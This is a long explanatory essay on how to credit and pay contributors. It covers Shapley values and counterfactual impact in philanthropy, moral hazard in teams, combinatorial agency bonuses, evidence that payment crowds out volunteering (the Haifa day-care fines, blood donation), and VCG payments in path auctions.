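This reply works beyond the one example because Alice's choice between P and Q changes only what the two donors achieve together, not what either could have achieved alone. So the option with the highest Shapley value always has the highest total. The same method gives the right answers in Parfit's rescue cases. When four others are ready to save the miners, your Shapley value is 28 lives if you go elsewhere and 26 if you join them. When the rescue would fail without you, it is 62.5 if you join and 50 if you don't.

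But Alice could have made the same decision by comparing 15 with 10. The Shapley value only adds a division of the credit, with 2.5 units for Bob. A commenter on *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* draws this distinction between sharing credit fairly and deciding what to do. Ord's objection is a good one against using a simple share to make decisions, but it doesn't count against using Shapley values to record who contributed.

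### Funders who meet every year

David Manheim accepted Ord's principle but thought it rarely applied to large funders. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, and in replies to comments on it, he argued that effective altruist funders are now big enough for others to take their behaviour into account. Even if such a funder commits its money last this year, the others will see what it did and adjust next year, so a decision that looks settled is one round of a repeated game.

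Suppose Bob pays his half of P early every year and Alice completes it, for 15 units a year. If she funds Q instead, this year yields only 10, because P fails. If that persuades Bob to fund R from next year on, every later year yields 20. Alice loses 5 units once and gains 5 in each later year, so she is ahead by the third year. If Bob would never switch, she loses 5 units every year until she goes back to funding P. So Ord and Manheim can both be right, one about contributors who respond to incentives and the other about contributors who don't.

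If Bob knows that Alice treats any payment as settled, he can also exploit this by paying for half of his favourite project before she has decided, because she will then finish it. This moves her $1,000 from Q to P, and their donations produce 15 units instead of 20. A donor who wants to follow Ord's hybrid should therefore ask whether the other donor would have committed so early if he had known that she ignores early commitments.

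*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) describes, with rounded figures, a real case that the charity evaluator GiveWell faced in 2014. A donor told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise about $6 million in total, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8 million. If GiveWell took the donor's $1 million as given, it would recommend that other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would end up with $6 million. If the donor had said nothing and given the money at the end of the season, SCI would have had $7 million. Treating the donation as fixed therefore gives the next donor a reason not to disclose their plans.

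Sempere's solution divides the gains from cooperating equally. The donor and GiveWell, whose research made the gift possible, each get half the credit for every dollar the donor gives to SCI. Each extra dollar achieves less at SCI, so the donor soon does better to buy GiveWell's half of the credit for an earlier dollar than to give SCI another. GiveWell would pass that payment on to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people and which GiveWell prefers once SCI has $6 million. The donor ends up giving about half a million dollars to each charity, as GiveWell had proposed.

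That result assumes that the donor would have had no good use for the money without GiveWell. A donor with a good alternative gets credit for what that alternative would have achieved plus half of what cooperating adds, which is more than half the credit for the gift. Sempere treats the two charities as parts of nature and notes that counting them as agents would have complicated the analysis without changing the conclusion.

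Manheim's own example is GiveWell's study of whether its grants lead two large funders of malaria programmes, the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, to spend less. GiveWell is trying to predict how these funders will react, so it doesn't treat them as fixed. Manheim objects that it uses the prediction to get others to spend more of their money, instead of working out with them how to do the most good in total. He thinks phrases such as "non-EA money" encourage this attitude. His essay shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how much good has been lost because funders followed it.

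### Three teams and one vaccine

Manheim also gives an example in which marginal contributions seem to undervalue everyone. Three western Covid vaccines won approval in December 2020, so with hindsight each added little to the other two. Suppose that beforehand each team had an independent 50% chance of success. Each then had a 12.5% chance (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team would succeed was 87.5%. If a working vaccine were worth three times its cost, a funder who valued each team at 12.5% of a success would fund none of them.

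A commenter on the essay put numbers on the problem. Success is worth 8, however many teams achieve it, and each attempt costs 2. With N teams trying, the total after costs is

8 × (1 − (1/2)ᴺ) − 2N

| Teams trying | Chance of success | Total after costs | Added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1 | −1 |

The best total is 2, with one or two teams. Suppose all three teams are still deciding whether to join, and each joins if its Shapley value is positive. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, calculated this value as (2 + 0 − 1)/3 = 1/3, because a team is equally likely to come first, second or third in the order, adding 2, 0 or −1 to the total. All three teams therefore join, and the total is 1.

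Treating the other teams' choices as fixed can be worse. A team that is certain the other two will try expects to add −1, so it withdraws. If all three reason this way, nobody tries and the total is 0. Each team has treated two strategic contributors as part of the environment, and has calculated correctly from a false belief about what they would do. A team that knew the others were withdrawing would expect to add 2 and would try.

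So a team needs to know what the others will do. The commenter proposes that teams with the same goal talk to each other and agree on who tries. If they can't talk, each can decide at random. The best probability of trying is then about 59%, which gives an average total of about 1.66. That is better than everyone joining, but it's still possible that all three try or that nobody does.

Parfit has a principle that applies to a team that actually does come last. He imagines that a thousand altruists have each poured a pint into a water cart for wounded men in a desert, and the cart is now full. A woman who arrives with one more pint has no reason to pour it in, because the cart would only overflow. The others were still right to pour theirs, since they had no reason to expect her. Similarly, three vaccine teams can all have been right to start, even if one turned out to be unnecessary.

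The example also counts against Sempere's more general claim that the total is best if everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar. Grilo pointed out that a positive Shapley value only shows that trying is better than doing nothing, and that a team would compare trying with its other options. But if the cost of 2 already represents what the team could have achieved elsewhere, all three still join. The problem goes away if a group's value is defined as the most it could achieve by choosing how many of its members try. A group of one, two or three teams is then worth 2. Each team's Shapley value is 2/3 whether or not it is chosen to try, but the teams would still need to choose who tries.

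After commenters pressed him, Manheim conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited his essay, but he did not accept that the problem was solved. He replied that telling funders to predict one another better amounts to telling them to get the right answer, and leaves out how they should cooperate.

### Whom to leave out of the credit

Shapley values give credit to anyone whose presence was necessary, which can be absurd. Suppose a bus driver accidentally drives off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and carries it to its destination ahead of schedule. The early arrival required both the accident and the rescue, so the driver gets half the credit. Marginal contributions don't fix this, because they would give the driver and Superman full credit each. In a more realistic case, a politician builds a road to win votes, and a charity later uses it to bring vaccines to remote villages.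 The politician gets half the credit for the vaccinations.

One proposal is to count only people who share your goals. This leaves out the politician, who didn't care about the vaccines, but keeps the driver, who presumably wanted the passengers to arrive on time. Leaving out the politician could be a serious mistake. If the charity offers to thank him publicly before the next election, he may build a road to another district. He is a strategic contributor whatever he thinks of vaccines, because he responds to votes and the charity can influence them.

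A better test is whether your decisions can change the other contributor's. Credit could not have caused or prevented the accident, because it wasn't a decision, so the driver is fixed and Superman gets the credit. The politician's existing road is fixed, but credit could influence whether he builds another. Bob is fixed if he has paid or is certain to pay, but not if Alice could persuade him to fund R.

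The test's result depends on who applies it. A small donor can treat a government's health budget as fixed because their gift won't change it, but a foundation that pays for a tenth of the programme probably can't treat it that way. The two may then claim different amounts of credit for identical gifts, and their claims won't add up to the programme's total effect. That is acceptable if each uses the number only to choose its next grant, but a published table of who achieved what would need to use the same list of contributors for everyone.

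Passing the test doesn't mean someone should be paid. A driver who knew Superman was available might go off the cliff on purpose to arrive early. He would be responding to incentives, and a bonus for early arrival would encourage him to do it again.

Parfit offers a different way to leave out bystanders. He suggests that the people who together produce a benefit are the smallest group of whom it is true that the benefit would not have happened if they had *all* acted differently. This rule credits both Newton and Leibniz with the invention of calculus and excludes a stranger who had nothing to do with it. But often more than one group fits the rule. If five people stand on the platform when four are enough to save the miners, the miners die if any two leave, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group. In the bus example, the driver alone and Superman alone each fit the rule.

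Any test also requires deciding what counts as one contributor. In the vaccination example, suppose the government consists of ten agencies, all of them necessary. Sempere calculates that the charity's Shapley value then falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000, and its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, even though nobody has acted differently. If more credit brought more funding, the agencies would gain by splitting up further.

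Sempere would have liked a measure that didn't need to distinguish Newton from the apple that fell on him, but he doubts that a coherent one exists. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* makes a similar argument against sharing credit: if you pay $100 for someone to deliver a life-saving medicine, your gift shouldn't count for half as much because the courier is a person and not a robot. Marginal contributions avoid this problem because calculating them doesn't require a list of agents. It does require predicting what the courier would do if you didn't pay, and that prediction may depend on whether the courier is a person or a robot.

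Giving no credit to people whose behaviour won't change can also seem unfair. Sempere imagines a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. In one version, Peter hears about it and phones Anna, who supplies all the money and work. In the other, Pamela phones Anna, and Pamela and Anna each supply half. If the phone call was necessary, Peter and Pamela both get half the credit, and Sempere would prefer a measure that gave Pamela more. But if Pamela is committed enough to help without credit, a funder concerned only with incentives would treat her as fixed and give her nothing.

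## Teams in which some members would work unpaid

In a team, leaving a willing member unpaid can affect the other members, because each member's effort depends partly on what the others do. The employer often can't see who did what. A delivery firm knows whether a parcel arrived by noon, but if it was late, the firm may not know whether the dispatcher planned a bad route or the courier rode slowly. It can then base their pay only on the joint result.

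### Partners who share everything they earn

Members of such a team bear the full burden of their own work but get only part of what it produces, which tempts them to *free-ride*, or do less and rely on the others. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) argued that controlling free-riding requires someone outside the team, called the principal, to run a pay scheme that doesn't always pay out exactly what the team earns.

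Suppose two partners, A and B, each earn their business £10 for every hour they work. Each extra hour costs a partner more in lost free time than the one before, and *a* hours cost £a²/2 in total. The efficient amount is 10 hours each, because beyond that an hour costs more than it earns. The business then earns £200 at a total cost of £100, leaving a surplus of £100. But if they split the earnings equally, each keeps only £5 of the £10 from an extra hour and stops after 5 hours. The business then earns £100 at a total cost of £25, and the surplus falls to £75.

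Other ways of dividing the earnings don't solve the problem, even if they include fines. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, completes Holmstrom's proof of this. Suppose both partners are working 10 hours, and A skips his last half hour. The business loses £5, and A gains free time worth about £4.90. To deter him, the rule must cut his pay by at least the value of that free time. But nobody knows who shirked, and the rule has to deter B too, so it must cut both partners' pay. The cuts come to nearly £10, but a rule that always shares out exactly what the business earned can't take away more than the missing £5.

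An owner can solve this by keeping whatever the business earns beyond what she pays the partners. She could pay each partner £60 if the business earns £200 and nothing if it earns less. Working ten hours costs a partner £50, so each gains £10 by working them and loses the £60 by stopping early. Holmstrom concluded that this gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships.

The scheme gives the owner a reason to hope that the team fails, because she keeps £80 if it reaches its target but £199 if it falls £1 short. It is also an equilibrium for both partners to stay at home, because either would have to work 20 hours to reach the target alone. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found another solution for people who dislike risk. His "massacre" contract punishes all members but one when the result is poor. The team can keep all its earnings, because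 people who dislike risk will work to avoid a gamble even if it costs them little on average.

Holmstrom's problem arises only if at least two contributors respond to incentives. If B would work 10 hours whatever he was paid, the partners could give him a flat £100 and let A keep the rest. A would then keep all of the £10 from each extra hour he works, so he would work 10 hours too, and they would reach the full surplus of £100 without an owner.

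But this arrangement is worse than an equal split if B does respond to pay, because B takes his £100 and stays at home while A works 10 hours to earn it for him.

| Total surplus | B works 10 hours anyway | B responds to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | £87.50 | £75 |
| Flat £100 to B, the rest to A | £100 | £50 |

On these figures, the partners should choose the flat payment only if they are more than two-thirds sure that B would work anyway.

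### The smallest bonus that works

*Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) studies an employer whose project depends on a combination of several people's efforts, which the employer can't observe. In the basic version of the model, each person either works or shirks, and the project either succeeds or fails. The employer can promise each person a bonus for success but can't fine anyone for failure. Everyone knows each person's cost of effort, so the model doesn't address how to get people to reveal private costs, for instance through an auction.

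Let c be the cost of a worker's effort and p the bonus. Working gives the worker

p × (chance of success if he works) − c

and shirking gives

p × (chance of success if he shirks)

Let D be the difference between these two chances, with everyone else's behaviour held as it is. The worker gains from working if pD is at least c, so the smallest bonus that works is

p = c / D

Suppose an urgent parcel arrives on time only if the dispatcher plans a good route and the courier rides it well. Each succeeds with probability 0.8 with effort and 0.2 without, and effort costs each £1 per parcel. If both work, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If only one works, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and if neither does, it is 0.04. So if the dispatcher works, the courier's effort adds 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48, and he needs a bonus of 1/0.48 = £2.08. If she doesn't work, his effort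 adds only 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, and he needs £8.33.

Now suppose the firm sends two couriers with copies of the same document, and *either* copy is enough. The chance of success is 0.96 if both work, 0.84 if only one does and 0.36 if neither does. A courier's effort now adds 0.12 if the other is working and 0.48 if the other is shirking, the reverse of the previous example.

| | Teammate works: D | Teammate works: bonus | Teammate shirks: D | Teammate shirks: bonus |
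|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 0.48 | £2.08 | 0.12 | £8.33 |
| Either is enough | 0.12 | £8.33 | 0.48 | £2.08 |

D is a person's marginal contribution to the chance of success. The bonus gets larger as D gets smaller, which is the opposite of paying people by what they add. If a courier's effort barely affects whether the document arrives, a small bonus for its arrival gives him almost no reason to make that effort. The firm will often do better not to hire him at all. With two copies of the document, the firm should pay one courier if a delivery is worth at least about £3.65, but both only if it is worth at least £118.75. With a dispatcher and a courier who must both succeed, it should pay both if a delivery is worth more than about £4.44, and otherwise neither.

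The average bonus is also more than the effort costs. When the dispatcher and courier both work, each collects £2.08 with probability 0.64, or £1.33 on average, for effort that costs £1. The extra 33p is what each would get on average by shirking, since the parcel would still arrive 16% of the time. An employer who could see effort would pay each of them £1 for it and save the 33p.

These bonuses succeed only if each person expects the other to work. If the dispatcher and the courier each expect the other to shirk, a bonus of £2.08 gives each a gain of only 2.08 × 0.12 = £0.25 from working, so neither will work. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2014), in *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, assume that when there are several equilibria, the employer can suggest the best one and the workers will follow it. They mention that Eyal Winter had earlier set a stricter requirement, that there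 be only one equilibrium. The firm could meet that requirement by offering the courier slightly over £8.33, so that he works whatever the dispatcher does, and offering her slightly over £2.08, which is enough once she knows he will work. Two people with the same costs and abilities then get very different bonuses, and the firm pays about £10.42 for each parcel that arrives instead of £4.17.

The bonuses also depend on how many people do the work, because someone working alone can't free-ride on anyone else's effort. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (*Combinatorial Contracts*, 2021) study one person who chooses among several hidden actions, and point out that in a team the incentives have to work for each member separately. If one person planned the route and rode it, for £2 of effort, one bonus of £3.33 would be enough instead of two of £2.08. If one courier handled both copies of the document,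 a single bonus of £8.33 would replace two.

### Relying on someone who won't work unpaid

If the firm is sure that the dispatcher would plan her routes well without a bonus, it can treat her effort as fixed and offer a bonus only to the courier. His effort still adds 0.48, so he still needs a bonus of £2.08.

If the firm is wrong about her, it loses the courier's effort as well. She gets nothing for working, so she shirks. The courier's effort now adds only 0.12 to the chance of success, so working raises his expected bonus by 25p but costs him £1. He shirks too, even though the firm calculated his bonus correctly for the colleague it thought he had. The chance of success falls from 0.64 to 0.04. If the firm judged the courier by his results, it would probably conclude that bonuses don't work on him.

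If an on-time parcel is worth £20 to the firm, the firm can compare the two possible mistakes. Its average profit per parcel is as follows, assuming the courier knows what kind of colleague he has.

| | Dispatcher works unpaid | Dispatcher needs a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pay both | £10.13 | £10.13 |
| Pay only the courier | £11.47 | £0.72 |

Paying the dispatcher unnecessarily costs the firm £1.33 a parcel, and leaving her unpaid when she won't work without pay costs it £9.42. The firm should therefore leave her unpaid only if it is at least 88% sure that she would work anyway. The threshold is this high because the two efforts depend on each other.

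When either of two couriers is enough, wrongly expecting courier B to work unpaid costs the firm slightly less. The firm pays neither courier, because it expects B to work anyway and adding A's effort wouldn't be worth £8.33 for a £20 document. Neither works, and the firm makes an average profit of £7.20 instead of the £15.05 it could have made by paying one courier £2.08.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the firm believes that B would shirk without pay, offers A £2.08 and expects 84% of the documents to arrive. In fact B works unpaid, so A's effort would add only 0.12 to the probability of delivery. A knows this and shirks. Because 84% of the documents still arrive, the firm can't detect the mistake from its delivery records, and it keeps paying A for B's work. It could find the mistake by stopping A's bonus for a few weeks, as it did with the courier's bonus in its earlier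 trial, and seeing that just as many documents arrived.

### Turning down free help

*Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2009) showed that an employer who can't see who worked can be worse off accepting a volunteer's help. Free help makes success more likely, but it can also give paid workers less reason to work.

Their example uses the same figures as the two couriers. Suppose a delivery is worth £4 and the firm pays only A. B makes no effort, but if the firm gives him a copy of the document, he still delivers it 20% of the time at no cost to anyone. With B's help, A's effort raises the chance of success from 0.36 to 0.84, so the firm must pay him £2.08 per success to make the effort worthwhile, and it makes 0.84 × (4 − 2.08) = £1.61 on average. If the firm doesn't give B a copy, A's effort raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.8. A then needs only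 1/0.6 = £1.67, and the firm makes 0.8 × (4 − 1.67) = £1.87. So the firm makes more money without B's help, although it delivers slightly fewer documents.

Babaioff and colleagues state that refusing B's help is best whenever a delivery is worth between about £3 and £118.75, but their own payment formula gives a much lower upper limit of about £10.42. Above that, the extra four percentage points of success are worth more than the 42p the firm saves in average pay.

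The quality of the free help also matters. If B volunteered and delivered the document 80% of the time, the firm should accept his help and stop paying A. It would then make 0.84 × 4 = £3.36. If a delivery is worth £4, the firm should turn B away when his chance of success is less than one in three, and otherwise keep him and pay nobody. A weak volunteer does harm because he gives the paid worker something to fall back on but isn't good enough to replace him.

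An employer who could see effort would never need to refuse free help, because it could pay A £1 for working regardless of what B did. Babaioff and colleagues prove that free help is also always worth using when each person's effort makes the others' efforts more valuable, as it does for the dispatcher and the courier. They also prove that if each person has a separate subtask, the only success rule that guarantees this for all costs and abilities is one that requires every subtask in a given set to succeed. Under any other rule, some pair of subtasks are substitutes, meaning that for some combination of successes and failures on the remaining subtasks, success on either one of the pair is enough.

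This can affect how a firm organises its staff. Suppose it has two dispatchers and two couriers, with the same abilities and costs as before. It could form two separate pairs, and the parcel would arrive if either pair got both jobs right. Or it could pool them, and the parcel would arrive if either dispatcher planned a good route and either courier rode well. If all four work, pooling is more reliable, with a 92% chance of success against 87% for separate pairs. But pooling gives each person someone else to rely on. When a delivery is worth £110, the firm makes about £75.60 with separate pairs, where all four people work. It makes about £74 with the pool, where it does best to pay only one dispatcher and one courier.

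Babaioff and colleagues found that an employer can sometimes gain when workers decide at random whether to work, because a worker who can't count on his colleague needs a smaller bonus. If a delivery is worth £118.75 and either courier is enough, the firm makes £98 whether it pays one courier or both. If each works 92% of the time, the bonus each needs falls from £8.33 to £6.72, and the firm makes about £98.80. The gain is small, and each courier is then indifferent between working and shirking, so he has no incentive to keep working exactly 92% of the time.

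### When the employer wants nothing for itself

An employer who gave up its own profit would still face free-riding. In *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (2024, revised 2025), Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen study what contracts can achieve when the aim is to maximize total *welfare*, the value of the project minus the cost of everyone's effort, as a government or charity might want. With one worker, the employer can achieve this by handing over the project's whole value. With several workers, each needs a share equal to the cost of their effort divided by what it adds to the project's value, and the shares can't total more than 100%.

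Suppose delivering a document is worth £10 to a firm, and either of two couriers can deliver it. The second courier's effort raises the chance of success by 0.12, which is worth £1.20 and costs only £1, so it would be best if both worked. But each would need a bonus of £8.33, and the firm can't promise £16.67 out of £10, so one of them has to stay idle. If one courier would work unpaid, the firm needs to promise only £8.33, and both can work.

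Aharoni and colleagues also compare the highest possible total welfare with the highest profit an employer could make. When each extra worker adds no more to a larger team than to a smaller one, the highest profit is always at least a fifth of the highest welfare. A method that finds a nearly optimal contract for the employer will therefore also do reasonably well on total welfare. There is no such guarantee when workers complement one another, and contracts chosen to maximise profit may then leave almost all the possible welfare unrealised.

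Both halves of this theory assume that effort is no burden to a volunteer, and that a bonus would be wasted on her but wouldn't change her attitude to the work. Experiments with real payments and fines have tested this assumption.

### Fining late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pick-ups at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents hadn't arrived. The contract gave the opening hours but no penalty for lateness. Most parents came on time anyway, so a manager could have regarded them as willing contributors who needed no incentive.

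The researchers counted late arrivals at ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least 10 minutes late. The fine was less than a babysitter's hourly wage. The centres added it to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who stayed behind. At the start of week 17, the six centres removed the fine without giving a reason. The other four centres never had one.

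| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres, with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres, never with a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended, but a manager who had tried the fine for only a week would have thought it was working. In the first week, the average at the six centres fell from 7.8 late arrivals to 6.5. It then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 in the next three weeks.

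One of several explanations Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that the fine gave parents information. Before, parents didn't know what would happen if they came late too often, and the centre might have excluded their child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. This also explains why lateness stayed high in the last four weeks, since the parents didn't forget what they had learned. A related possibility is that once many parents came late, others had less reason to hurry, because one more late parent hardly matters to a teacher who has to stay anyway.

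Another explanation is that the price changed the social norm. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they shouldn't exploit, and then, once it had a price, as a service they could buy. This explains the increase well, but it needs a further assumption to explain why parents didn't feel guilty again when the price went away. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that using three norms to explain three facts isn't ideal.

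They could not rule out either explanation, and a manager would respond differently to each. If the fine reassured parents that the centre was lenient, she could announce a fine together with a serious penalty for repeated lateness. If it made them feel entitled to be late, the penalty would have to be large enough to replace guilt as a deterrent.

Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that fines always have this effect, and they expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Their study covers only ten centres in one city, Haifa. In later online surveys about a similar situation, respondents expected to be late less often under a fine and to return to their old habits when it ended. But people don't always predict their own behaviour well, and these respondents, unlike the parents in Haifa, didn't have to pay.

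The same researchers also ran an experiment with rewards. They paid everyone 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an intelligence test. Three groups were offered an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels respectively for each correct answer, and a fourth was offered nothing extra. The group offered 0.10 shekels did worst, even worse than the group offered nothing extra.

The payment formula can take account of this. Let w be how much the dispatcher values doing her job well, apart from any money. She works if

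w + pD ≥ c

Suppose w is £1.20 and her effort costs £1, so she works unpaid. If the offer of a bonus makes her see the job as a transaction, w might fall to £0.40, and she would need at least another £0.60 to keep working. Her effort adds 0.48 to the chance of success when the courier works, so the bonus would have to be at least £1.25. A bonus of £1 would add only £0.48 to her expected pay, and she would stop working. The courier, who was relying on her, would stop too, and the chance of success would fall from 0.64 to 0.04.

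A dispatcher who would work unpaid still responds to incentives if a small bonus makes her less willing to work. A firm should therefore offer her either no bonus or one large enough to make up for the willingness it destroys. Trying a small bonus first is risky, because removing it may not restore her willingness. In "A Fine Is a Price", parents at day-care centres in Haifa picked up their children late more often after a fine for lateness was introduced, and they continued to do so after it was removed.

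### Paying blood donors

The best-known argument for leaving willing people unpaid is about blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would drive away people who give out of altruism, an effect economists call *crowding out*. He also thought that payment would lower the quality of the blood. *A fair exchange*, an article on paying kidney donors, recounts the objection of the economists Gary Becker and Richard Posner that paid donation in the United States at that time was producing more blood per person.

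*Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008) reports a field experiment in Sweden that found some evidence for Titmuss's view. The researchers offered some people the chance to become donors without pay, offered others 50 kronor (about $7), and let a third group choose between taking 50 kronor and giving it to charity. Payment cut the number of women willing to become donors by almost half, but made no significant difference among men. Letting women give the money to charity completely reversed that drop, although the blood service spent the same amount per donor. The women were apparently put off by how taking the money would change the meaning of their donation, rather than by the money itself.

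Other evidence is more favourable to rewards. In a World Bank blog post, the economist Mario Macis described a 2013 review of research on rewards for giving blood, which he wrote with Nicola Lacetera and Robert Slonim for the journal *Science*. Early evidence against payment came from uncontrolled studies with unrepresentative samples, and later evidence came from surveys and laboratory scenarios that asked hypothetical questions. The three economists looked instead at field studies with large, representative samples of people actually giving blood, and argued that these studies were reason to reconsider the opposition to incentives.

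The kind of reward seems to matter. *Motivational Factors and Barriers to Voluntary Blood Donation* summarises earlier findings that a gift card significantly raised turnout in the short term, while a single free health test, such as one for cholesterol, did not. A more comprehensive set of tests did bring donors back. Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation*, studied rewarding blood donations with a gift of humanitarian aid to someone else. They conclude that combining blood drives with aid programmes could increase the blood supply at little extra cost. As with the Swedish charity option, donors can accept such an offer and still regard their donation as a gift.

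China has tried rewards on a far larger scale. A study in *The BMJ* in January 2026, summarised in HealthDay's *China's Honor Model Incentives Tied to Increase in Blood Donations* (2026), used data from blood stations in 26 provinces between 2012 and 2018. Provinces gave honoured donors benefits such as free bus travel and free outpatient consultations. Donations were 3.55% higher by the end of the policy's second year and 7.70% higher by the end of its fifth. The benefits were worth money, but provinces gave them as an honour rather than as payment for each donation. The growing effect suggests that the benefits did not reduce donors' willingness over those years, although the provinces, unlike the Haifa centres, did not adopt the policy at random.

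Reviews have reached different conclusions partly because they count different things. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) combined the results of experiments with financial and non-financial rewards. According to *A fair exchange*, it found that rewards had no effect on how likely people were to donate, but it included few studies. An average of zero could also hide gains from some rewards and losses from others. In Sweden, for example, the effect depended on the donor's sex and on what happened to the money. The most recent of these reviews, *The efficacy of interactive communication interventions for motivating blood donation* (Boult, Douglass and colleagues, 2026), collects 36 studies of recruiting donors through conversation and contact, an approach that avoids the risk that payment poses.

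Payment is most likely to crowd out people's willingness to help when it is small, when they had been acting out of kindness or obligation, and when accepting it changes what their action means to them or to others. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that well-designed rewards can increase prosocial activities without much crowding out, and that the effect depends on how organisers describe a reward and whether donors are used to being offered one. The risk may be greatest when payment stops. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) describes the same concern about paying landholders to protect nature, where the evidence is also mixed.

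Rewards can be wasteful even when they don't make anyone less willing to contribute unpaid. If a blood service rewarded every donation and donations rose by 7.7%, it would give out about 14 rewards for each extra donation, 13 of them to people who would have given anyway. IZA World of Labor also warns about substitution. A donor who comes for a gift card may have skipped another blood drive across town, so the total gain can be smaller than the gain at one drive. The service could save money by rewarding only people who hadn't given blood for a year, but that would give regular donors a reason to stay away for a year.

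## Suppliers whose costs are private or known

A buyer can often see that a supplier delivered, but only the supplier knows what delivery cost. An employer may have the reverse problem, knowing what a job costs a worker but not whether the worker did it. If the buyer promises to cover the supplier's cost, the supplier has a reason to exaggerate it. The buyer can treat the supplier as strategic and pay extra for an honest report of the cost, or treat the cost as known and pay exactly that.

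### Paying for an honest answer

One of Nisan and Ronen's examples was buying a route across a network in which every link has a different owner. Suppose a government agency wants to send data between two cities. The cheapest route has three links, which belong to companies A, B and C, and carrying the data costs each company £1. The only alternative is a direct line, which everyone knows costs £6.

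If the agency paid each company whatever cost it claimed, A could claim £3.90. The route would seem to cost £5.90, still less than the direct line. But if all three companies claimed £3.90, the route would seem to cost £11.70, and the agency would choose the direct line, using £6 worth of resources on a job that needs only £3 worth.

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, removes the reason to exaggerate. The agency chooses the route with the lowest reported total. Each company on it then receives, in the wording of *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2010), the cost of the shortest path without its link minus the cost of the chosen path excluding its own. For A this is

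6 − 2 = 4

B and C also get £4 each, so the route costs the agency £12.

A's report determines whether the agency uses A's link, which happens if A reports less than £4, but it doesn't affect the £4 payment. A's true cost is £1, so any report below £4 earns it the same £3 profit, and any report above £4 earns it nothing. If A's true cost were £5, an honest report would keep it off the route, while a report below £4 would get it £4 for work that cost £5. So A can never do better than to report its true cost. The reports of B and C can change the £4 threshold, but the same argument applies to any threshold, so A should be honest even if it thinks the others are lying.

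Archer, in a thesis on mechanisms of this kind, points out that for every link there must be a route that avoids it. If all routes used A's link, there would be no threshold and A could demand any amount. Archer also notes that mechanism design often treats payments only as a way to get honest reports, while the designer's aim is something else, such as finding the cheapest route. An agency that cared only about its own bill would buy the direct line for £6. VCG suits an agency that wants to use as few resources as possible and doesn't mind the companies making a profit.

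Each company's £3 profit equals its marginal contribution, because without that company the job would use £6 of resources instead of £3. The three links are complements, so these contributions add up to £9, although the whole route saves only £3. If the agency already knows a company's cost, it can avoid paying that company this profit.

| Costs the agency knows | Paid to companies with known costs | Paid to the others | Total |
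|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | £12 | £12 |
| A's | £1 | £8 | £9 |
| A's and B's | £2 | £4 | £6 |
| All three | £3 | – | £3 |

Knowing A's cost doesn't change what B and C receive, because A was already reporting it truthfully. But if the agency thinks A's cost is £1 when it is £2, A will refuse £1, and the agency will have to use the £6 line even though the three links could have done the job for £4.

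### How large the overpayment can become

Archer gives a general formula. If the cheapest route has k links and costs L, and the alternative costs L(1 + ε), VCG pays

L(1 + kε)

In the example, L is 3, k is 3 and ε is 1, which gives 12. Overpayments can be large even when routes compete closely, if there are many links. Suppose a route has 100 links that cost £1 each, and the alternative costs £110. Each company gets 110 − 99 = £11, so the agency pays £1,100, ten times the cost of the alternative. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009) gives an extreme case in which n links cost nothing and a single rival link costs 1. VCG then pays 1 for each of the n links.

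The overpayment also depends on who owns the links. If one company owned all three links in the first example, it would receive £6 for them. It could get £12 for the same work by registering as three separate companies.

A different rule might seem likely to do better, perhaps one that favours routes with fewer links. *Frugal path mechanisms* (Archer and Tardos, 2002) considers rules that give each route a score based on its links' reports and choose the route with the lowest score. All of these can overpay as badly as VCG. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, extended the result to every rule under which honesty is always each owner's best strategy. If the cheapest route P and a separate alternative Q have at least k links each, any such rule will sometimes pay at least

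cost of P + ½k × (cost of Q − cost of P)

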